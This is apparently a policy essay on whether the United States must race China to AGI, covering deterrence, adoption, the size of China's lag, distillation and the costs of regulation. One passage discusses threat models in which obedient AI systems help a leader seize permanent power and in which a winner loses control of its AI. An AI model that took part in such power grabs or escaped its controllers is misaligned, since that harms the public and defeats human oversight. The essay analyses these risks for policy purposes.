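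Fearon argues that a disarming attack would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Raising the figure for each weapon to 99.9 percent gives about 90 percent, which still leaves one chance in ten of losing a city or more. The defender can lower the attacker's odds further by using decoys or moving its weapons at random.

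The assumption of independence matters because an attack on the command network might disable every weapon at once. Fearon answers that states can cut these systems off from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do today, and that jamming a command network only gains the attacker time unless it then destroys the weapons or overthrows the government. Even a perfect missile shield would leave a country open to nuclear attack. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that such a shield could not stop, and a desperate state could smuggle a small bomb into an enemy's port.

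North Korea shows how nuclear weapons could protect a country that comes second. It has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it or force it to give up its bombs. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. He concludes that neither China nor America could conquer the other by reaching AGI first.

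A country that came second could still lose a lot. Fearon accepts that better targeting and hacking could help an attacker take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces nearby. He also admits that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of officers or leaders. Rendall and colleagues think he is too quick to set superintelligence aside on the grounds that nobody can define what it would do. A threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, which is a fair objection to any confident forecast, including Aschenbrenner's. But a state needs to be nearly certain of success before it attacks a nuclear power, so the defender only has to keep success in doubt. Fearon's case is therefore stronger unless an intelligence explosion moves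 too fast for the defender to adapt.

### Getting AI into use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing a technology first matters as much as people who make the race argument suppose. A review from the IMF (2024) explains that he opposes the view that the first country to enter a new industry rises to the top, which the historian Paul Kennedy helped to popularize. Ding told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he looked to history for lessons about AI and found evidence against this view in every case he studied. The cases were the first two industrial revolutions and the contest between America and Japan in computing.

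Japan is the clearest example. Many Americans in the 1980s and early 1990s feared that it would overtake the United States because its companies led in consumer electronics and semiconductors, but it never did. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Jeffrey Ding's book, Ding attributes this to America's larger pool of software engineers and computer scientists, who brought computers into ordinary workplaces. Computers, like electricity, are a general-purpose technology, which almost every industry can use. Ding said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users".

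A country with the second-best AI could still gain more economically than the leader if more of its workers used AI. In a hypothetical example, country A's AI makes the work it is used for 10 percent more productive, but only a fifth of the workforce uses it, so output rises by about 2 percent. Country B's AI adds only 8 percent, but half the workforce uses it, so output rises by 4 percent, twice as much as in A.

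If Ding is right, the contest is mostly about adoption, and the debate about regulation has centered on the wrong rules. Requiring a few frontier developers to report accidents has little direct effect on whether a hospital in Ohio buys a diagnostic tool. The hospital is more concerned with whether anyone has tested the tool, whether privacy law lets it use patient records, and who pays if the tool misses a tumor. Clear answers to these questions could speed up adoption, even when the answers are regulations. Vague liability, a slow approval process, or a scandal that made patients refuse AI could slow it down. On this view, premise 3 is a much better objection to badly designed rules on use than to safety rules for frontier laboratories. Government spending on training engineers and helping small firms install AI may also do more for national power than building the next model first.

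Ding's history is a limited guide to AI. His theory applies only if AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and he acknowledges that such forecasts are speculative. Factories could not adopt electricity until people learned new skills, but a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work of installing itself, and it might improve faster than other countries could adopt it. The three industrial revolutions are good evidence if AI progress is gradual, but weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, because none of them included one.

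### Whose victory would be safer

Aschenbrenner fears above all that the Chinese Communist Party would misuse a decisive lead in AI. Past dictatorships ended partly because soldiers and police could refuse orders, and because people could plot in secret. Robots that always obey would remove the first check, and AI surveillance with near-perfect lie detection could remove the second. A dictator might then stay in power permanently, at home and perhaps everywhere. Aschenbrenner cites the Party's detention of about a million Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong as reasons for this fear. He argues for democracy on the grounds that nobody knows which values are right, so the world needs a system that lets people find and correct mistakes. He says this case does not depend on Americans having better values.

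An American monopoly on superintelligence could destroy that system too. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could empower dictators inside the United States. Fearon cites Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who describe how a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI project could build an AI workforce loyal only to himself. Aschenbrenner himself writes that whoever controls superintelligence could probably overthrow the American government, and he hopes that "the wisdom of the Framers" will prevent abuse. But the Constitution divides power among people who need each other's cooperation, and obedient machines would make that cooperation less necessary. Courts, elections and a free press still give a democracy more chances to stop a takeover early, so the comparison favors America, but by less than comparing the two governments today would suggest.

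All of this bears on C, the damage from being overtaken in the inequality Δp × C > H. Leaving aside lesser losses such as markets or Taiwan, one can write

C = s × (1 − l) × (r − h) × D,

where s is the chance that a lead becomes decisive, l is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, r and h are the chances that the rival and the home country would use a decisive lead to impose a permanent tyranny, and D is the damage such a tyranny would do. This assumes that s and l are the same whoever wins. If s is 20 percent, l is 25 percent, r is 60 percent and h is 10 percent, then C is 7.5 percent of D. If h is 30 percent, C falls to 4.5 percent of D. These figures are only illustrations, and D could be so large that even a small share of it would be terrible. But someone who calls Chinese tyranny the price of coming second has counted D and left out the other terms.

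Aschenbrenner also wants America ahead because a lead would give it time to be careful. With a lead of two months it would rush through the intelligence explosion, whereas with two years it could pause for six months to make sure its systems were safe. It could also offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting safety rules. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would wait quietly to lose and that Washington would care about safety once it had won. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it, and a government that rejects every rule because it might slow it down has already ruled that out.

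## Whether the rival is racing and would carry on alone

Premise 2 is that a rival is pursuing the lead and will not slow down if the other country does. Either claim could be true without the other. China might be racing towards AGI but agree to stop if America stopped. Or it might not be racing, yet still overtake America if America stopped, because Chinese companies would keep improving their products.

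### What China is aiming for

Several Chinese companies openly want to build AGI or something beyond it. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap to superintelligence that ends with AI improving itself. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, decided that AGI was a good bet after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Until then his company had been considering other ventures, including nuclear fusion and air taxis. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden its AI division to train on other companies' models. One reported reason is that he thinks copying can narrow the gap but makes it hard to get ahead, which suggests that he wants ByteDance to lead.

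The Chinese state has spent heavily on chips, and set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for them in May 2024. This is weak evidence that it is racing to AGI, because a country that cannot freely buy the best chips has to make its own whether it wants superintelligence or just AI in its factories.

Other policies suggest that China is not racing. The "AI Plus" plan that its cabinet published in August 2025 sets targets for adoption, including more than 70 percent penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said on the podcast Your Undivided Attention that a government that wanted a Manhattan Project and had a limited stock of leading chips would probably not tell local officials to put AI into healthcare and manufacturing. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that when Washington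 approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it, in order to protect the domestic chip industry. A government that thought superintelligence was close, and that the winner would take everything, would probably have bought every chip on offer.

China therefore appears to have a few companies that want AGI and a government that mainly wants AI in wide use and an end to its dependence on foreign suppliers. The companies would struggle to finance a race alone, since the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The government could change its mind quickly, though, and if it does, it will already have the chip factories, which take much longer to build.

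### Two rivals that America misjudged

The United States has overestimated a rival before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket that could carry a warhead to another continent, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap". By September 1961 analysts had photographs from the first spy satellites and cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, according to later accounts. America had several dozen missiles by then, and later deployed 1,000 of a newer type, the Minuteman.

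The analysts estimated what Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Moscow would produce it. Someone who infers a race to AGI from China's talented researchers and its companies' roadmaps is reasoning in the same way. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so its announcements are partly advertising.

American intelligence had earlier made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviets would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. They tested one on 29 August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, and other spies had given them the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Intelligence agencies that considered only what Soviet scientists could do unaided were bound to predict too late a date.

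We can't tell from these cases which mistake Washington is making now. But they suggest that the number of chips in Chinese data centers is better evidence than speeches, and that estimates of Chinese progress have to include what Chinese companies take from American ones.

### Chinese reactions to the slowdown debate

When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese experts interviewed by the state-run newspaper Global Times did not believe them. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported their view that Amodei and the Republican leaders who opposed him both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments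 had not given them an overwhelming lead. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for AI to develop openly and inclusively. He did not say whether China would match an American slowdown.

An English-language state newspaper is poor evidence of what Beijing would do. But the suspicion has a basis, because Amodei also asked Washington in his essay to tighten chip controls and crack down on Chinese companies that copy American models. His plan would therefore have slowed China whether or not China agreed, and Chinese officials are unlikely to see that as restraint they should reciprocate.

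Some people who know both countries think it is a mistake to fear that China would press ahead alone. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, called the idea that China would carry on and win "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Beijing has slowed its own companies before. They held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the first rules on generative AI, as Sheehan recalled in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. But Beijing acted for its own reasons, and most of the testing it still requires concerns political and social content. This shows that China could slow down, but not that it would do so because America had, which only talks between the two governments could test.

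### How far behind Chinese models are

If China did carry on, how soon it would get ahead would depend partly on how far behind it started. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many benchmarks into one index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Most other measures show a similar gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and found that the gap was widening, but an independent index showed it holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint American and British assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, although Moonshot claimed it matched the best American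 models.

Differences in scores are harder to interpret than lags in months, because they don't convert directly into time and can make the race look nearly tied or lopsided depending on the measure. Global Times cited a Stanford report that put the performance gap at 2.7 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that by November 2026 the best American model scored 65 on one popular index and the best Chinese model 47.

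The lag of open-weight models differs from the lag of Chinese models, though people often confuse the two. Open-weight models can come from any country. The British government's AI Security Institute found that the best of them matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. The two lags are close today because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. They could diverge if an American company released a stronger open model, which would shrink only the open-weight lag, or if Alibaba kept its best model private, since the Chinese lag could then shrink without any change in what people can download.

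All of these figures measure how long ago the American frontier was where Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time a follower would need to reach today's frontier. A Chinese model that matches the American frontier of seven months ago might need seven months to match today's, or much longer if it got that far with American help. When Sacks says that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", he treats a backward-looking figure as a forecast.

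### Why the gap is not wider

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published the most detailed attempt at such a forecast in late 2026. It relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which has three steps:

1. Top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute, that advantage alone should put America about 13 months ahead.
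3. Copying through distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap of about 6.5, close to what Epoch observes.

The arithmetic is easier to follow if each equal step in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. A compute advantage of R then gives a lead of

13 × log R / log 16 months.

80,000 Hours likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That would cut R from 16 to 4 and the lead from 13 months to 6.5, so the two descriptions agree.

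Distillation is only one form of drafting, a term from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. Chinese laboratories can also adopt techniques that American ones have already proved, steal secrets, or wait for prices to fall. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for exclusive new datasets and training exercises, which the suppliers later sell to others for much less. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* attributes part of the Chinese lag to the wait for that exclusivity to end. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

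There is little doubt about the scale of distillation. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told a Senate committee that Anthropic had reported three Chinese firms using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September 2026 Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba alone. How much the Chinese models gained is much less certain. IFP had to calibrate its estimate on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it learned from 800,000 examples produced by DeepSeek's strongest model. A large model that is already near the frontier has less to gain than a small model learning from a much stronger one.

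Some specialists think people exaggerate the effect of distillation. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that DeepSeek's share of the activity in Anthropic's first report was quite small. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation could improve models only to a limited extent and did not fully explain what Chinese laboratories had achieved.

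Chinese developers getting more out of each chip could explain the rest. ChinaTalk doubts this, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries spread to America too. But the fit between IFP's estimate and the observed gap doesn't settle the question, because the gap would still be seven months if the compute advantage put America 10 months ahead and distillation recovered three of them for China. Only the estimate of how far China could get without American help would change.

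Copying a rival's innovations also cannot fully make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that even a company that immediately knew how to reproduce those innovations would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they cannot be copying everything.

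### Cutting the rope

American companies and the US government have begun to test this dependence by trying to end it. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defenses. A gray market in China still resells access to Claude. When Claude writes software, the customer can see the code and the actions it takes, and Chinese developers can check that code by running it. Coding is also where they appear to have relied most on American models.

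In November Washington added a licensing rule for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the defenses against distillation. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The reports rest on anonymous sources, and every AI company misses deadlines, but the delays are what one would expect if Chinese progress depended on American models and chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan said that limits on distillation would mostly slow updates to existing models in the near term, while limits on compute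 would greatly affect the large training runs behind new flagships.

China's own chips are the largest uncertainty over the next few years. American companies make about 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, according to 80,000 Hours, which expects American chips to still supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found, however, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, that Chinese chips were closing the gap on several measures, though they still faced major bottlenecks. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. On the formula above, doubling China's compute while America's stayed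 the same would shorten the American lead by about three months, and halving it would add three.

### If America slowed down

Hindustan Times compares Chinese AI to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison holds only while the leader keeps advancing. If the leader stops, the follower can reach a fixed target but must then make further progress on its own. The Soviet Union shows both possibilities. AI Under Heaven, drawing on the historian Chris Miller's work, recalls that Soviet engineers copied American computer chips one for one and stayed behind because American chips kept improving. A bomb design is a fixed target, since it works just as well years later.

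How much of its lead America can safely give up therefore depends on what Chinese laboratories could do alone. Suppose Chinese progress continues at its present pace while American progress slows to a fraction v of its present pace. China then overtakes America after G / (1 − v) months, where G is the starting gap in months. G is the seven months that Epoch observes if Chinese laboratories can build on everything they have copied as though they had discovered it themselves, but closer to 13 if they would have to redo that work with their own compute.

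| American progress | Overtaken after, if copied gains last | Overtaken after, if China must redo the work |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 7 months | 13 months |
| Half the present pace | 14 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarters of the present pace | 28 months | 52 months |

On either assumption, a complete and permanent halt would lose the lead within about a year, so proponents of the race argument are right to treat a one-sided moratorium as a serious risk. A year at half pace would use up six months of the lead, which is nearly all of it in the first case and less than half in the second. The truth is probably in between, since a copied model can help its owners write code and run experiments. These figures also assume every month of progress is worth the same, which would not be true in an intelligence explosion.

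ChinaTalk concludes that even restricting American laboratories' compute or methods would lose the United States a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it. Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP are more cautious. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the risks, and they recommend first extending the lead over China to allow time to manage whatever goes wrong.

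### Holding models back

Delaying the public release of finished models differs from pacing because American laboratories keep making progress during the delay. The delay is meant to leave time for safety tests, and it also leaves Chinese laboratories with older models to learn from.

Epoch dates models by their release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this, making the true gap about nine months. If American laboratories held each new model for another six months, the effect would depend on how much Chinese laboratories rely on public American models. If they rely on them and stay seven months behind their release, the true gap would grow to 15 months. If they don't need them at all, the true gap would stay at nine, but the best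 American model on sale would be only one month ahead of the best Chinese one.

The same policy could therefore preserve or widen America's real lead while making it look as if China had almost caught up. A commercial lead could shrink, because customers would care about the models they can buy. But the models inside the laboratories matter more for military power, or for reaching an intelligence explosion first. Delay does not stop theft, and keeping a valuable model unreleased for eight months gives spies longer to steal it. Delay also adds less protection if the new defenses already work, since they would already have deprived Chinese laboratories of the same six months of copying.

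### Who gains from talk of a race

Many people who warn about China have money at stake in the response. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and colleagues, describes technology actors as "power brokers" in the US–China race. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the race narrative has taken hold in the United States, and quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls the Chinese threat a "performative manipulation" that helps executives and the White House sell an unpopular technology. One of its examples is the businessman Kevin O'Leary, who was trying to build a very large data center in Utah over local opposition when he told CNN that China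 would take the lead if Americans stopped building them.

A speaker with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and O'Leary's data center would give America more compute whatever his reasons for building it. Motives matter most when nobody can check a claim, and outsiders can check at least some of these claims. A more useful test is whether people who say months are decisive also support policies that would save months. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said China is "nanoseconds behind", yet he wants to sell it more of his company's chips. Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was advising the White House, and the New York Times found he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies. He says ethics officials approved his role.

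Huang defends his position by arguing that Chinese developers who use American chips remain dependent on American technology. That is a reasonable argument about market share. But if every month counts, selling a rival the input it most lacks makes little sense as a way to stay ahead, and would probably reduce the lead by more than a rule requiring American developers to report accidents.

The people who describe China as dependent have interests too. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation, and it has asked Congress to make such distillation illegal. A ban would protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. The company's account also supports the case for regulation, because a rival that relies on American models and chips is less able to carry on alone.

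## How much regulation costs the country that adopts it

Premise 3 is that regulation slows a country enough for it to lose its lead. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so a rule that delays American developers by three days would not end their lead, but a delay of a year probably would. Most people who argue publicly about regulation don't compare the delay with the lead, although several people have tried to estimate the burden of particular rules.

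### Disclosure and testing

The main American laws on frontier AI are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and singles out developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, as McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains. Those developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

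The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety laws in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guessed that METR and a similar nonprofit, Apollo Research, spend $5 million and $15 million a year on testing, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6, then unreleased, to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise this to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and for tracking where chips are. With a total added cost of about 2 percent, a developer that could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

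This is an informal estimate, based on guesses and conversations. The closest official estimate is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations would have reported their plans to the department every quarter and answered its questions about safety tests and security. The department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that the rule would cover at most 15 companies, which would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying.

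Industry groups thought the estimate was too low, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, also suspects that officials underestimate these burdens, partly because government auditors have found that many such figures rest on agency staff's personal judgment. He asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and the highest answer was 1,140 hours per company in the first year. The official estimate was 333. Chatbots are weak evidence, but the cost would be small even if the official figure were far too low. At ten times the official hours and $400 an hour, the 15 companies would together spend $20 million a year, less than a thousandth of the cost of one $25 billion training run.

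The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a more detailed estimate for the strictest draft of the European Union's rules on general-purpose models. It includes five extra employees for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, and a system of documentation and quality control. The total is about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1.34 percent of the investment in the model, and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26, or 0.07 percent. The Future Society favored stricter rules. It counted the full price of the chips as investment, and the percentages would have been higher if it had counted only the cost of renting them.

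Compliance is a much heavier burden for small developers, because its cost less than doubles while the investment grows more than thirtyfold. This supports Andreessen's worry that regulation favors large companies, and is a good reason for thresholds like California's. Thresholds based on compute don't help everyone, though. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) points out that open-source projects rely on informal contributors in several countries, who are poorly equipped to track and report who owns a model and how it is protected. Some of these costs may fall, since AI systems could run evaluations and compile the reports, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts.

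Delay could set a country back far more than paperwork. If a rule delayed every training run by two weeks, America would lose two weeks of its lead, about five times what it would lose from a 2 percent increase in cost. None of the duties on Alexander's list makes a developer wait for an official's permission. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) recounts that President Trump nevertheless cancelled an order on voluntary government testing in May 2026 because he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead". In June he signed a version that reduced the testing period before release from 90 days to 30. Even if the 30-day period were compulsory, it would delay releases but not research.

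### Limits on compute

A government that wanted to slow AI down could limit the compute that developers use. One can convert such a limit into months with the Institute for Progress's estimate, on which a 16-fold compute advantage is worth about 13 months and halving American compute would therefore cost about three. If a limit leaves developers with a fraction k of their compute, the loss is

13 × log(1/k) / log 16 months.

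A 10 percent cut would cost about two weeks, and a 75 percent cut about six and a half months.

The conversion assumes that chips and better methods together multiply a developer's effective compute by about 13 each year. As a rough check, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 2 to 2.9 months. At that rate, halving a developer's compute would set it back slightly less than three months. But such estimates are fragile. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, halving it would set a developer back six months.

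A freeze on compute sets a country back more than a one-time cut because the loss grows each year. If American compute would otherwise triple every year, a freeze would leave it two-thirds lower than it would have been after one year and eight-ninths lower after two. By the same formula, America would lose about five months of its lead in the first year and a total of ten by the end of the second.

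The conversion from compute to time also fails if AI research becomes self-accelerating. It includes only the effect of compute on model quality, so a 10 percent cut causes a one-time delay of two weeks. If AI systems do most of the research, compute also determines how fast that research goes. If a 10 percent cut in compute made research 10 percent slower, the developer would lose another 1.2 months every year, and those months would matter more in an intelligence explosion.

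For the same reason, a limit on using AI to automate AI research, another form of pacing that ChinaTalk discusses, has no simple equivalent in chips. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, forbidding its use would cut progress to two-thirds of its present pace, a loss of four months a year. China would then overtake America after 21 months if it could build on everything it had copied, or after 39 months if it had to redo the work. Someone who thinks automated research is the most dangerous part of AI development might accept that loss, but it is much larger than the one SB 53 imposes.

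### Rules for the users of AI

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, originally required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions to assess every year whether their systems might discriminate, tell people about the AI, and let them appeal its decisions. Astral Codex Ten argues that such rules threaten American competitiveness more than safety laws do. A small business may decide that using AI isn't worth the legal risk, or a startup may lose to a company with better lawyers, and a lead in chips does not make up for either.

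A similar rule in California lets consumers opt out of some automated decisions. According to Rinehart, the state's economists expected each business to need 240 to 360 hours of programming in the first year, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810. In their middle scenario, the rule applies to 26,163 businesses, which makes 6 to 9 million hours in total. That is more than a thousand times the hours the Commerce Department expected its frontier reporting rule to require, because far more organizations use AI than train it.

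California estimated that the rule would cost about $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, or about $2 billion to $3 billion over ten years. Rinehart's ten-year estimate is $18 billion to $28 billion. Both totals are small relative to California's economy, which produces about $4 trillion a year. Other proposals could be more expensive. AEI (2025), a think tank skeptical of regulation, estimated that a California bill called AB 1018 would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade, but it got these figures from language models.

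Estimates of compliance costs leave out the businesses that never adopt AI because of the rules, and nobody knows how many there would be. They also leave out any customers who accept AI because they can appeal its decisions. These rules barely affect American laboratories' lead, but if Jeffrey Ding is right that adoption matters more than invention, a country worried about China should design them more carefully than any other AI rules.

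### Measured effects on innovation

Economists have measured how some earlier regulations affected innovation, and not all the results are reassuring. Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because the count of lost apps doesn't distinguish popular apps from abandoned ones.

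Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in Europe and the United States before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. European startups made about 18 percent fewer deals than the comparison predicted and raised about 40 percent less in the average deal. The comparison accounts for changes that affected both regions, such as a worldwide downturn, but not for anything that happened only in the United States at the same time. The data also covered only the first few months after the law took effect, when some investors may just have been waiting to see how officials would apply it.

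Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labor rules that apply to firms with 50 or more employees. Firms just below the threshold were less likely to patent inventions, and they innovated less than other firms in response to rising demand for their products. Growing would have brought them under the rules, so they had less reason to invent things that would help them grow. The researchers estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by 5 to 6 percent, almost entirely through fewer minor improvements. Radical inventions seemed unaffected, presumably because they are worth enough to justify crossing the threshold.

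This is good evidence that a threshold can discourage firms that are close to it. A developer with $490 million in revenue might delay a product to avoid California's strictest duties. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google, which are too far above the threshold to avoid the rules by staying small. Unlike frontier safety laws, the GDPR applies to a vast number of small firms, because it governs the personal data that ordinary apps collect.

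People who warn against regulation often point to Europe as a whole. Brookings cites research that the GDPR reduced profits by 8 percent, and notes that the United States attracted €62.5 billion of private AI investment, compared with €9 billion for the EU and Britain together. The legal scholar Anu Bradford accepts that digital regulation has real costs, especially for smaller firms, but thinks other causes explain most of the gap. In Abiri's summary, these are Europe's shallow and fragmented capital markets, punishing bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policies and inflexible labor markets. The French study fits her account well, since it concerns labor law. But several of these causes are themselves forms of regulation, so her argument defends privacy and AI rules better than regulation in general.

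Most figures for the cost of the EU's AI Act are forecasts. The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thought large companies could mostly manage even the most demanding requirements in the accompanying code. The act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems would be harder on small firms. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports an estimate by Germany's statistical office that complying would cost about $600,000 per system at first and $100,000 a year after that. Brookings gives a figure of €400,000 per company, along with a projection that the act will cut AI investment in Europe by 20 percent over five years. That projection was made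 before companies had to comply with most of the act and has yet to be tested.

Abiri goes further than Bradford and argues that good regulation often speeds innovation. He cites a British program that let financial firms test new products under supervision. Firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Some of that difference probably arose because promising firms were more likely to get in and finish, and another study he cites found an increase of only 15 percent. He also cites a review of 58 studies in which environmental rules encouraged innovation. Those rules may have produced cleaner cars, but that doesn't show they sped up the progress carmakers would have chosen to pursue anyway. Similarly, AI safety rules might produce better safety research without making models more capable.

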